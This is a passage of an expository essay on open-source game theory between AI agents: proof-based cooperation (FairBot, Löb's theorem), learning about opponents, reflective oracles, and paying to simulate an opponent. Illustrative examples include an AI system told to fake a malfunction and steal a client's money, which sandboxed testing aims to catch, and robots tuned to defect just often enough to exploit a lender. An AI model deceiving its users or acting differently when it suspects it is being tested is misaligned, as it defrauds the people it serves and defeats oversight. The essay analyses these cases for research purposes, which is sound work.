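2. Suppose S has a proof. The proof system can check it and so also prove that S has a proof. Together with S, this gives a proof that the programs cooperate.
3. The programs act on such a proof, so they cooperate. This shows that if S has a proof, the programs cooperate, which is exactly what S says. So S is true.
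4. Steps 2 and 3 are themselves a proof of S. Since S has a proof, the programs cooperate.

The circular reasoning leads to cooperation because each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. A proof of defection would not make FairBot defect, since it defects only when it finds no proof of cooperation. The same argument therefore can't show that two FairBots defect.

Barasz and colleagues analyse a FairBot that can search through proofs of any length, which no real machine can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and shows that two FairBots cooperate even if each searches only proofs of up to k characters, as long as k is large enough. Andrew Critch published this version of the theorem in a journal in 2019.

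The limit can greatly affect the outcome. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove, in at most k characters, that its opponent will defect. Against a program that always defects, it finds no proof if k is 10, so it cooperates and gets 0. If k is a billion, it finds a proof and defects.

Unlike Tennenholtz's program, FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use a different proof system. It also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, though defecting would earn it more. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it also finds a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

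The main objection to proof-based programs is the time they need, which grows exponentially with the length of the proof if they go through texts in alphabetical order. Critch and colleagues answer that programs could try the most promising proofs first, and that two programs starting with the proof of their own cooperation would finish almost at once. This helps when the programs are designed for each other. But Cooper and colleagues point out that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what it will do. This seems to me the more serious difficulty for AI systems in conflict, though a program could still run the network without such a proof.

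### A program and its mirror image

Critch and colleagues call the version of FairBot with a length limit k DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its counterpart is CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other if k is large enough, even though CupodBot looks friendlier than DupocBot. Löb's theorem now applies to the statement that both defect, because CupodBot defects when it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

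Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. Each program is the other with the two moves swapped. If this symmetry carried over to the proof system, the programs would have to make opposite moves, and DupocBot would be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector. But "cooperate" and "defect" might behave differently inside the proof system, since a statement might have a short proof while its mirror image has only a long one.

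Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, closed the gap by building a proof system in which the two moves are interchangeable. One move stands for 0 and the other for 1, but no axiom fixes which is which. Swapping the moves throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length, so whenever one program's search succeeds, its mirror image's search succeeds too. DupocBot and CupodBot are mirror images, so they make opposite moves when they meet, with DupocBot defecting and CupodBot cooperating whatever the limit k. With the payoffs above, DupocBot gets 4 and the more trusting CupodBot gets 0.

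The result applies to this particular proof system, and a less symmetrical system could in principle give a different answer. But it holds for every k, while Critch and colleagues had conjectured it only for large k.

Duclaux and colleagues wrote out their whole theory in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks each step of a proof. This is worthwhile because people easily make mistakes about these programs. For example, Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They stated, in an exercise marked as easy, that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. But Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every program if its limit is large enough. A statement that begins "if I cooperate" is automatically true of a program that defects, so a proof that the program will defect is enough to make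 it defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

### When nobody knows whether a search succeeds

Duclaux and colleagues used Lean to analyze all 78 pairings among twelve programs, including each program with itself. They settled 69 and left nine open. In all nine, the difficulty is that one program's prediction is true only because another program's search fails.

In one of the open pairings, DupocBot meets a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. DupocBot isn't CupodBot, so the other program finds no such proof and cooperates. DupocBot would cooperate in return if it could prove this within k characters. But to do that, it has to prove that no text of up to k characters is a proof that DupocBot is CupodBot, which may take more than k characters.

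Duclaux and colleagues show that the failure of a proof search sometimes can't be proved within the search's own limit. Suppose a program searches, up to some limit, for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false. So it defects. If the failure of a search could always be proved within the search's limit, this program could find a proof that its search fails and that it therefore defects. It would then cooperate, contradicting the proof.

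Whether DupocBot's proof fits depends on how long a proof a system needs to show that it contains no contradiction of up to n characters, which is an unsolved problem in logic. If the proof fits, both programs cooperate and get 3 each. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects and gets 4 while the other gets 0. Both programs always stop, so the outcome is definite, but no one knows what it is. Running them would settle it in principle, though there are far too many texts to check in practice.

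Duclaux and colleagues also worked out the equilibria of a game in which each player picks one of eight programs. For two of the pairings, they had to assume that a search whose outcome is unsettled fails. The equilibria fall into three groups. With the payoffs used here, each player gets 3 in the first group, 2.5 in the second and 1 in the third. When they simulated populations in which higher-earning programs became more common, every population ended up cooperating. When they assumed instead that the two searches succeed, 95.9 percent of populations did. This is some evidence about which equilibrium to expect, but only for programs from a short list the researchers chose, and two opponents that meet once have no population to evolve in.

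In the two-front game, proof-based programs can do worse than simulating ones. Suppose the attacker strikes North if it can prove that the defender guards the South, and otherwise strikes South. The defender guards the North if it can prove that the attacker strikes there, and otherwise guards the South. The defender never finds this proof. If it did, it would guard the North, but the attacker strikes North only after proving that the defender guards the South, and a sound system can't prove both that the attacker strikes North and that the defender guards the South if the defender is in the North. So the defender always guards the South, and the attacker would win with probability 0.9 if it could prove this.

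Whether the attacker can prove that the defender's search fails depends on the two programs' limits on proof length. If the attacker's limit is long enough to write out a check of every text that the defender examines, it finds the proof, strikes North and wins with probability 0.9. If the defender's limit is sufficiently longer than the attacker's, any proof the attacker found would let the defender prove that the attack was coming and guard the North, so the attacker can't find one. It strikes South, meets the defender and wins with probability 0.2. If the limits are equal, the attacker needs a proof, within its own limit, that a search of the same length fails. Whether such a proof exists is again an open problem.

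## Can two agents both hold correct beliefs about each other?

Programs that read each other's source code can sometimes reach an outcome by proof or simulation. Most opponents don't reveal their code, so each side has to form beliefs about the other and revise them as the conflict goes on. Since the 1990s, game theorists have asked whether two sides that learn about each other this way can both end up with correct beliefs.

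### How an agent learns an opponent

A Bayesian agent starts with hypotheses about its opponent's strategy and a prior probability for each. After each of the opponent's moves, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of that move under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add to 1. It predicts the next move by averaging the hypotheses with these weights, and chooses whatever does best against that average.

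Suppose the two armies play the two-front game many times. At first, the attacker thinks it equally likely that the defender always guards the North and that it guards the North at random 70 percent of the time. If the defender guards the North in the first five rounds, that had probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 0.7⁵ = 0.17 under the second, so the attacker now puts 86 percent on the first. If the attacker ever sees the defender guard the South, it can rule out the first hypothesis.

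Learning of this kind is quick if the defender's true strategy is among those the attacker considers. Suppose the defender follows a deterministic plan and the attacker's prior gives that plan one chance in 1,000. Then the attacker's probability for the defender's whole sequence of moves can never fall below 1/1,000, however long the game lasts. Each round in which the attacker gave the actual move a chance of 50 percent or less at least halves that probability. Ten halvings would take it to 1/1,024, so there can be at most nine such rounds. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the expected total error, on a logarithmic scale, is at most −log w, where w is the prior probability of the truth.

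The guarantee fails if the truth isn't on the list, and an opponent that is also learning will often be missing from it. Suppose each army believes that the other picks its front at random with a fixed but unknown probability, and initially treats every probability as equally likely. Each estimates the probability by counting the other's past choices. The attacker strikes North as long as it thinks the defender will guard the North with probability 0.7 or less, and the defender guards the North as long as it thinks the attacker will strike there with probability 0.4 or more. Here is what the two armies do.

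| Rounds | Attacker strikes | Defender guards | Defender's estimate, as the phase begins, that the next strike is North |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | North | North | 50% |
| 3–6 | South | North | 75% |
| 7–8 | South | South | 38% |
| 9–10 | North | South | 30% |
| 11–15 | North | North | 42% |
| 16–24 | South | North | 59% |
| 25–28 | South | South | 38% |

The armies go round the same circle as the published forecasts did, but more and more slowly. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in constant-sum games the overall shares of moves approach the equilibrium odds when both sides learn in this way, so each army will eventually be right that the other chooses North 40 or 70 percent of the time. But it will still be wrong about the next move, because it treats its opponent as a weighted coin when the opponent actually makes the same move many times in a row and then switches. Anyone who knew both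 counting rules could predict every round, but neither army does because neither considered that its opponent might be counting too.

### A grain of truth

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied a game that repeats forever, in which each side knows its own payoffs, sees every move, and plays a best response to its beliefs about the other. Those beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some positive probability, however small, to the other side's actual strategy. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if both sides' beliefs contain a grain of truth, play eventually comes as close as one likes to an equilibrium of the repeated game. Neither side has to know the other's payoffs or assume that the other is rational.

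So equilibrium can be the result of learning, but the proof doesn't establish that two learners can have such beliefs. In a trivial case, both start out certain of the same equilibrium, so they are right from the beginning and learn nothing. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) repeats a better example from Kalai and Lehrer, based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player assigns probabilities to a list of strategies the opponent might use. Every strategy on the list either cooperates forever or cooperates up to some round and defects from then on, and all of them defect permanently once anyone has defected. A player who expects its opponent to defect first in round 20 does best to defect first in round 19, which is also a strategy on the list. Whatever probabilities the players start with, their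 best responses stay on the list.

If the attacker's best response isn't on the defender's list, we can add it. But that changes the defender's beliefs and may change its best response to one that isn't on the attacker's list. Adding that response may in turn change the attacker's best response. Meulemans and colleagues call this circular dependency the core of the problem. A solution needs a list that already contains the best responses of agents whose beliefs are based on that list.

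An agent can't give a positive probability to every conceivable strategy, because there are too many. It can do so for every strategy that a program can compute. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent from 2000, uses hypotheses of this kind and halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that produces it. But no program can compute AIXI's own choices, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among the first one's hypotheses, and the two are not guaranteed to ever predict each other.

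### Optimising against predicting

The economist John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that for many games no list will do, if we ask for some properties that look harmless. His results apply to repeated games in which neither side has a move that is always at least as good as its others, and in which a side that commits to one definite move can guarantee itself less than its opponent could hold it to. The two-front game qualifies: the best definite strike guarantees the attacker 0.3, while the defender can't hold it below 0.48. As Wyeth and colleagues state the result, no set of strategies meets all four of these conditions:

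1. Each side learns to predict the other's moves.
2. If the set contains a strategy, it also contains simple variations, such as the same strategy with the names of the moves swapped.
3. For every strategy in the set that randomises, the set also contains a definite strategy that only makes moves to which the random one gives more than some fixed small probability.
4. Each side always has a nearly best response in the set.

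Here is a rough version of the argument for the two-front game. Suppose the attacker's best response to its beliefs is deterministic. By the second condition, the set also contains a defence that works out which front this attacker will strike next and guards it. If the attacker learned to predict that defence and responded well, it would strike the unguarded front and win with probability at least 0.6. But the defence guards whichever front the attacker strikes, so the attacker wins with probability at most 0.3. The attacker therefore either never learned to predict the defence or isn't responding well. The third condition extends this argument to attackers that randomise.

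The defence is another contrary program, which the attacker can't dismiss as far-fetched because it is no more complicated than the attacker's own strategy. Kalai and Lehrer's example avoids this problem only because its list of strategies is too short to include any such program.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion in 2001, starting from uncertainty about payoffs. A rational player has to watch its opponent to predict it, while acting on the predictions it already has. The opponent learns from those actions and may change what it does next, which makes the prediction wrong.

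Foster and Young's proof relies on exact ties having zero probability. In the two-front game, the attacker's two strikes are equally good, and so it is willing to randomise, only when it thinks the defender guards the North with probability 0.7. If the attacker has a slight private preference for the North, worth as much to it as an extra 0.001 chance of winning there, its point of indifference moves to 0.701. The defender doesn't know this and has no reason to choose exactly 0.701. Foster and Young add a small random amount to every payoff, drawn from a continuous range, so the chance of an exact tie is zero and the attacker has a definite best move in each round. If the defender learned to predict that move, it would guard that front every time, and an attacker that predicted this would attack the other front. So with probability one the two don't learn to predict each other, and their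 play doesn't approach an equilibrium.

### What a reflective oracle answers

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer by itself. An oracle for Turing's halting problem, for example, determines whether any program will stop. It wouldn't help here, because the opponent would have it too, and it can't determine whether programs that use it will stop.

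Fallenstein and colleagues define an oracle that can predict programs that consult it. This is the idealised predictor that handled the contrary program by answering at random. Given a number p and the text of any program, including one that consults the same oracle, it answers whether that program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. Only if the probability is exactly p may it give either answer, with any odds. This freedom also lets two opponents consult the oracle about each other.

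In the two-front game this works as follows.

1. The attacker writes a test program that outputs 1 with probability ½ + ½ × (chance of winning in the North − chance of winning in the South). This is above one half exactly when North is the better strike.
2. The attacker asks the oracle whether the test program outputs 1 with probability greater than one half. It strikes North on a yes and South on a no.
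3. The defender does the same with its own chances of holding each front.

Each agent's test program depends on the other agent's move, which depends on the answer to a question about that agent's own test program. The process still ends, because each agent asks one question and then acts, and no program has to simulate another that is simulating it.

If the oracle gave definite answers, the two sides would cycle as before, so both questions must be exactly on the borderline. That happens only at the equilibrium odds, so the oracle must answer yes to the attacker 40 percent of the time and to the defender 70 percent of the time. Although neither side decided to randomise, the oracle's answers produce the odds of the mixed equilibrium.

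Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the oracle draws a new random answer each time, even to a question it has already answered. A defender that repeated the attacker's question would therefore learn the attacker's odds but not its move.

They also prove the converse, that for every equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to play it. So there is a correct oracle for each of the three equilibria of the escalation game. If two agents share an oracle, it determines which equilibrium they play, and neither agent chooses it.

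### A list that contains its own readers

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein, uses this oracle to build the kind of list that Kalai and Lehrer needed. The list contains every strategy that a program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can carry out.

Some programs on the list never give an answer, and there is no general way to identify them all, so the oracle assigns the missing probability. If a program strikes North with probability 0.3 and South with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat it as striking North with any fixed probability from 0.3 to 0.5. Every program then counts as a complete strategy, so an agent can give each one a positive prior probability and still use the oracle to compute the resulting forecast of the next move. The agent can also compute the value of each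 of its own moves to any finite precision. That isn't enough to confirm a tie, but the oracle can compare two moves directly and may answer at random if their values are equal. A program with the oracle can therefore play the agent's best response, so the best response is also on the list.

This list alone doesn't guarantee equilibrium, because an agent that doesn't know the rules of the game may be too cautious to learn them. If it wrongly believes that striking South would bring disaster, it never strikes South and never learns otherwise. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein therefore turned to agents that explore by Thompson sampling. Such an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. They proved that in any game the oracle's programs can describe, the probability that these agents play nearly best responses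 to one another approaches 1.

Wyeth, Leike, Taylor and their colleagues say that the earlier paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns ordinary Bayesian agents with no added exploration. They give a proof for such agents in repeated games with known payoffs, and show that the agents needn't know their opponents are Bayesian.

Neither impossibility result rules this out. The list breaks Nachbar's third condition because it contains a random strategy that no deterministic one can imitate. In round t, this strategy queries the oracle for what program number t would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy has a number on the list. If its number is 57, then in round 57 it makes a move that the random strategy would never make.

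Wyeth and colleagues' answer to Foster and Young seems weaker to me. They allow only payoffs that a program can compute, and Foster and Young's payoffs, drawn from a continuous range, have no chance of being computable. So the two theorems are about different games and don't conflict. Their second reply is that the oracle can fill the gaps in a way that makes the values of two moves tie exactly. That is enough for a proof, but the equilibrium then depends on exact ties, which a real agent that rounds its numbers could hardly maintain.

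The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, two Thompson samplers won't necessarily learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

### Approaching a verdict without knowing how close

No program can be a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means a program can produce a series of guesses that gets as close as we like to the right answer, though we never learn how close it has got. For example, to guess whether a program ever stops, we can run it and keep guessing "never", changing the guess to "stops" if it does. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but while the guess is "never" we can't tell whether it is final.

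A simulator built on such an oracle would keep revising its estimate for as long as it runs. It might output 0.48 for a year and then change to 0.60. An ordinary estimate, such as one from repeated runs, comes with a margin of error, so the two armies know when it is precise enough. For this simulator, no program can compute in general how long to wait for a given margin. If one could, we could wait that long and so compute the oracle, which is impossible by an argument similar to Turing's.

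The question is difficult because the answer must cover every possible program. For a single round of the two-front game, the two sides can calculate 0.48 by hand.

### Agents that predict themselves

In all this work, an agent has beliefs about the world outside it and treats its own choice as separate. Meulemans and colleagues instead make each hypothesis a whole universe, which includes the agent's own behaviour as well as everything it observes. They call such agents embedded. An embedded agent learns from its own actions as well as from its observations, since each action rules out universes in which it would have acted differently.

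This matters when the two agents may be similar, for instance because both are copies of one AI model. An embedded agent chooses the action that would lead it to expect the best outcome, a rule philosophers call evidential decision theory. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, cooperating leads the agent to expect a better outcome than defecting does, because the copy must be making the same choice.

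Their main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical and care only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it puts the probability that it faces a copy above 50 percent. Suppose each agent starts with that probability at 10 percent, and suppose an unrelated player would defect in the first round with probability 50 percent, in both of the first two rounds with probability 25 percent, and so on, halving with each round for a few rounds. Both agents begin by defecting. Each time their moves match, the probability they assign to facing a copy rises, first to 18 percent, then to 31, 47 and 64. They cooperate from the fifth round on.

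If the agents had instead expected half of all unrelated players to defect forever, the probability they assigned to facing a copy would never have passed 18 percent, and the same two programs would have defected for good. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high starting probability of a copy because the description of a universe with two copies of one program is about half as long as that of a universe with two different programs. This argument is reasonable, but agents with other priors would not be making a mistake that experience could correct.

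Mutual cooperation in a single round isn't a Nash equilibrium, because each agent could do better by defecting if the other's move were fixed. Embedded agents don't assume the other's move is fixed, so Meulemans and colleagues define two new kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent does the best it can given its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also share one view of how their choices are linked, and use it to judge what would follow if one of them acted differently. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the choices aren't linked. In repeated games, embedded agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and they rule out no action. If they also start from identical beliefs, they approach an embedded equilibrium.

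Under these definitions, the equilibria of a constant-sum game no longer all give the same odds of winning. Suppose the attacker in the two-front game believes that the defender, being a copy of the same system, will guard whichever front it strikes. It expects to win with probability 0.3 in the North and 0.2 in the South, so it strikes North. The defender believes that the attacker will strike North whatever happens, so it guards the North. Both beliefs are consistent with everything either side sees, so this is a subjective embedded equilibrium. The attacker wins with probability 0.3, but it could have guaranteed itself 0.48 by choosing a front with a weighted coin toss that the defender couldn't predict.

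If the agents also have to learn what their actions lead to, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any combination of deterministic strategies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. An agent can keep making a poor move because it expects every other move to end terribly and so never tries one. The same is true of agents that treat themselves as separate from the world, so self-prediction isn't the cause. In such a setting, a simulator can't find the correct verdict by looking for beliefs that experience doesn't contradict, because every definite verdict would pass that test.

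### What this leaves for finite agents

The proofs establish that two agents can each reason fully about the other without contradiction, as long as they predict the probabilities of each other's moves rather than the moves themselves. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein call their solution "purely theoretical", and its requirements make it impractical.

The easiest requirement to relax is that the oracle answer every question. Fallenstein and colleagues show that if there are finitely many questions, and the programs in them consult the oracle only about those questions and only a limited number of times, then the oracle's answers form an equilibrium of an ordinary game. With n questions and at most B consultations per program, the game has n × (2B + 1) players with two moves each, so ten questions and five consultations give 110 players. An equilibrium always exists, and a program can approximate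 it with a known margin of error, but nobody knows a fast way to find one for every such game.

It is harder to justify the assumption that the two agents share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and struggle to see what would justify it, except perhaps among members of one culture or parts of one mind. Two armies that had never agreed on anything would have no common oracle. They would come closer to having one if they accepted the same simulator, because each could consult it about the other. But if both consult the simulator while choosing their moves, it helps create the equilibrium it reports, and the war might have gone differently without it.

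Learning an opponent's strategy can also take too long. The bound on a learner's errors depends on the probability it assigned to the truth at the start. Under a prior like AIXI's, an opponent whose shortest description is a billion bits long starts with a probability of about 2 to the power of minus a billion, and the bound then allows about a billion rounds in which the learner does no better than guessing. Such a bound is no help in a war fought only once. An agent needs far fewer rounds if it has a better prior, which it can get by learning how its opponent was built. If the opponent is a modified copy of a system the agent already has, the agent only has to learn the modifications.

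## How does an opponent change when it expects to be simulated?

An agent that expects its rival to simulate it can adapt before the conflict starts, unlike the agents in the last section, which learned about each other while they played. It can randomise, hide the information a simulation would use, or commit to a strategy before it knows anything about its rival. Whether this helps depends on who can read whom and how much they learn.

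### Who can read whom

In the two-front game, a side that must make a definite move does worse if its opponent can read it but it can't read its opponent. The table compares the two cases with the equilibrium, in which neither side can read the other.

| Who can read the other side | Attacker strikes | Defender guards | Attacker's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the defender | North | North | 0.30 |
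| Only the attacker | South | North | 0.60 |
| Neither | North with probability 0.4 | North with probability 0.7 | 0.48 |

A settlement based on these odds would give the attacker 48 of the 100 if neither side can read the other, 30 if only the defender can, and 60 if only the attacker can. Reading the other side is therefore worth 18 to the defender and 12 to the attacker.

A readable attacker can get back to 0.48 by tossing a weighted coin, as long as the defender learns only the odds. But if the attacker's commander tosses the coin a week early and writes the result into the orders, a defender that reads the orders will guard the correct front every time. The attacker then wins with probability 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.24, which is worse than the 0.30 it would get by always striking North. A computer program that randomises can have the same problem, because many programs calculate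 their random numbers from a starting number, and anyone who has that number can calculate the draws in advance.

### Paying for a simulation

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn exactly what the other will do, including the result of any random draw. The simulated player either doesn't know whether this has happened or can't react to it.

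In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in the bank, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI system to manage it. If Bobble is honest, they split a $50,000 profit. But Bobble can also instruct the system to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Alice expects this and keeps her money in the bank, so neither gains anything.

Now suppose Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the system in a sealed test environment and find out what it will do. If Bobble is always honest, Alice can save $7,000 by not checking, but if she never checks, Bobble does better to steal. So it isn't an equilibrium for Alice always to check and Bobble always to be honest. In equilibrium, Bobble steals 7 percent of the time and Alice checks five times in six.

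Neither has a reason to change strategy. If Alice trusts Bobble without checking, she expects 0.93 × 25,000 − 0.07 × 100,000 = $16,250. If she checks, she never loses her savings and expects 0.93 × 25,000 − 7,000, which is also $16,250. Bobble gets $25,000 by being honest. If it steals, it gets $150,000 when Alice hasn't checked and nothing when she has, which also averages $25,000. Both are better off than when Alice left her money in the bank.

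If the programmer charged only $3,500, Alice would still check five times in six, but Bobble would steal half as often. Alice's rate of checking has to leave Bobble indifferent between honesty and theft, and the programmer's fee doesn't affect Bobble's payoffs. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that as the cost of simulation changes, the simulated player's behaviour changes steadily while the simulator's stays the same, except at a finite number of thresholds where both can jump.

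Alice may not trust Bobble even when she can check. If Bobble steals more than 72 percent of the time, Alice's expected profit from an honest system is less than the fee, so she walks away without checking. Bobble then has no reason to become more honest. Simulation makes a better equilibrium possible, but this one still exists.

Kovařík and colleagues extend this result to all games in which trust is the only obstacle, meaning that both players would do better than in any equilibrium without simulation if the simulated player could first commit to a definite move. Except in some games with exact ties, adding simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided that simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

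### When simulation does harm

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a constant-sum game, where there is no trust to build, the option to simulate can only help the simulator and can only hurt the player it simulates. In the two-front game, suppose the defender can give up 5 of its 100 points to learn the attacker's actual move. In equilibrium, it does so three times in four and otherwise guards the North without looking. The attacker strikes North 87.5 percent of the time and wins with probability 0.30, whichever front it chooses. The defender gets 70 points from its chance of winning, gives up 3.75 on average, and is left with 66.25 instead of 52 (ignoring the 10 that each side loses by fighting).

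At a price of 20, the attacker still gets only 30. The defender now spends an average of 15 on simulation and keeps 55, which is 3 more than it would have without simulation. Of the 18 the attacker loses, 3 goes to the defender and 15 is spent on simulation. The defender stops paying only when the price passes 24, and the attacker's chance then returns to 0.48.

In other games, simulating hurts the simulator. Suppose the second side in the escalation game always reads the first side's plan before choosing its own. The first side can then escalate safely, because the second will see this and hold back, leaving the first with 80 and the second with 20. The second side would do better if it could prove that it hadn't read the plan. In games like Chicken, according to Kovařík and colleagues, paying a player to simulate removes every equilibrium except the one that favours its opponent.

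Simulation can also hurt both players. In another of their examples, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. The second partner then puts the money in an account with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and the penalty for a wrong guess is severe, so the first partner doesn't try to steal. But a first partner who can cheaply simulate the second can find out the password. The second partner expects this and refuses to start the business, so both would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use.

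In some games, both players benefit from simulation only if it lowers the simulator's payoff, but not by too much. Kovařík and colleagues show that, if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no fast method can tell for every game whether simulation would help. But finding the equilibria is easy when the payoffs have no special pattern and simulating lowers the simulator's payoff only slightly.

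### Learning the odds but not the draw

It is a strong assumption that a simulator can predict a random draw, because an AI system might use a physical source of randomness that no simulation can reproduce. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the simulator learns only the probability of each move the other player could make.

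This protects the attacker in the two-front game, because the defender gains nothing by learning the attacker's equilibrium odds, but it leads to a bad outcome in the trust game.

In the 2025 version, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, who uses a robot to act for him. If the robot cooperates, each earns $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps the $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn how likely the robot is to cooperate. If Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates, he would do better with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, because Alice would still lend to him after simulating it. The same reasoning takes him to 98 percent, and so on. Including the $2,000, Alice avoids an expected loss only if the robot cooperates at least 85 percent of the time. But she can't get the $2,000 back after the simulation, so she will lend whenever she expects to gain from the loan itself. Bob can therefore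 go down to just above 83.3 percent, where her expected gain from the loan is almost zero.

Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't pay $2,000 to simulate Bob before making a loan worth almost nothing to her. If she lends without simulating, Bob sends a robot that always defects, so she keeps her money, as she would if simulation didn't exist. In the 2023 model, Bob couldn't exploit Alice this way because she would have foreseen the actual defection and refused to lend.

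The 2025 paper proves that the problem extends beyond loans. If the simulated player sees the simulator's move before making its own, simulation that reveals only the odds never adds an equilibrium that is better for both players. The theorem assumes that the simulated player never picks a reply when another would be better for both. The simulated player can respond as harshly as possible to every move except the one it wants, and make that move barely better for the simulator than what it could have secured anyway. The simulator then gains too little to cover the cost of simulating.

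The researchers found three kinds of exception. In the first, Alice can choose how far to trust Bob, and the robot can't tell which level she has chosen. For example, she could place the money somewhere safer, where cooperation earns each of them $10,000 and defection costs her only $25,000. If Bob's robot cooperates less than about 88 percent of the time, Alice will switch to the safer arrangement after simulating, and Bob will lose the larger loan. So he has a reason to keep the robot's cooperation rate at 88 percent, where the full loan is worth about $5,900 to her.

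If simulation costs $2,000, then in equilibrium Bob sends the 88 percent robot 92 percent of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8 percent. Alice simulates about 31 percent of the time, lending in full if she finds the 88 percent robot and nothing if she finds the one that always defects. The rest of the time, she uses the safer arrangement without simulating. On average, she earns about $3,400 and Bob earns about $17,200, whereas neither would earn anything without simulation.

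The second exception is games in which the players must first agree on a joint project and then trust each other within it. Bob sometimes switches to the project he prefers, so Alice has a reason to find out which one he has chosen. The third exception concerns privacy. If the business partner in the earlier example picks a password at random after the simulation, the first partner can learn that the password is random but not what it is. Simulation can then benefit both partners, but it would reveal the password if it could predict the draw.

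### Agents that may be inside the simulation

So far, only one side has simulated the other. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a device that uses both agents' code to simulate their meeting and shows both the result before they move.

A single simulation doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. When the real agents see its result, they know that they are real and that nobody will observe them afterwards, so both defect. Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the simulated agents a device of their own, which simulates another pair with another device, and so on. The simulations look exactly like reality to the agents in them. To end the chain, each device has a small chance, say 1 percent, of not running. The innermost pair moves first, without seeing any simulation. The pair outside it sees what they did and moves next, and so on up to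 the real agents. Only the real agents' moves affect anyone's payoff.

An agent that has seen 50 nested simulations still has only a 1 percent chance of being real, because each layer starts with the same 1 percent chance of refusal, however many layers the agent has seen. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 4 for a lone defector and 0 for the other agent) and both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. An agent that defects gets 4 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents in the next layer out see the defection and defect too, so the real agents get 1 each. Defecting is worth 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03, while cooperating is worth 3. Cooperation remains an equilibrium even if the device refuses two times in three.

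Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is strategically equivalent to a game that the agents repeat without knowing which round will be the last. Any pair of strategies gives the same expected payoffs in both, with the innermost simulation corresponding to the first round and reality to the last. The equivalence lets the researchers apply the "folk theorem", a standard result about repeated games. If the device rarely refuses, the agents can sustain any payoffs they could reach together, as long as each gets more than the minimum the other can force on it.

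The theorem covers unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, one agent insists on defecting against a cooperating partner whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten. With the payoffs above, the first agent gets about 3.1 and the second about 2.7. The second accepts because refusing would lead to mutual defection and a payoff of 1. The first agent could even defect against a cooperator almost two thirds of the time and still leave the other with slightly more than 1. Kovarik and colleagues expect that agents would agree to use such a device only if it improved on the default outcome, but an agent that expects 1 by default gains even from this harsher arrangement.

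In the escalation game, joint simulation can sustain a payoff of 50 for each side, or almost any split in which each side gets more than 20. It makes cooperation possible without determining the terms, and program games have the same problem. In the two-front game, joint simulation changes nothing, because each side can still secure its share of the value by randomising.

Another fragile condition is that nobody knows how deep the simulations can go. If the device could run at most 100 layers, an agent that had seen 100 would know that it was real and would defect. An agent that had seen 99 would know that any agents outside it would defect whatever it did, so it would defect too, and so on back to the innermost pair. Real computers have limits, so the agents would have to stay uncertain about what those limits are.

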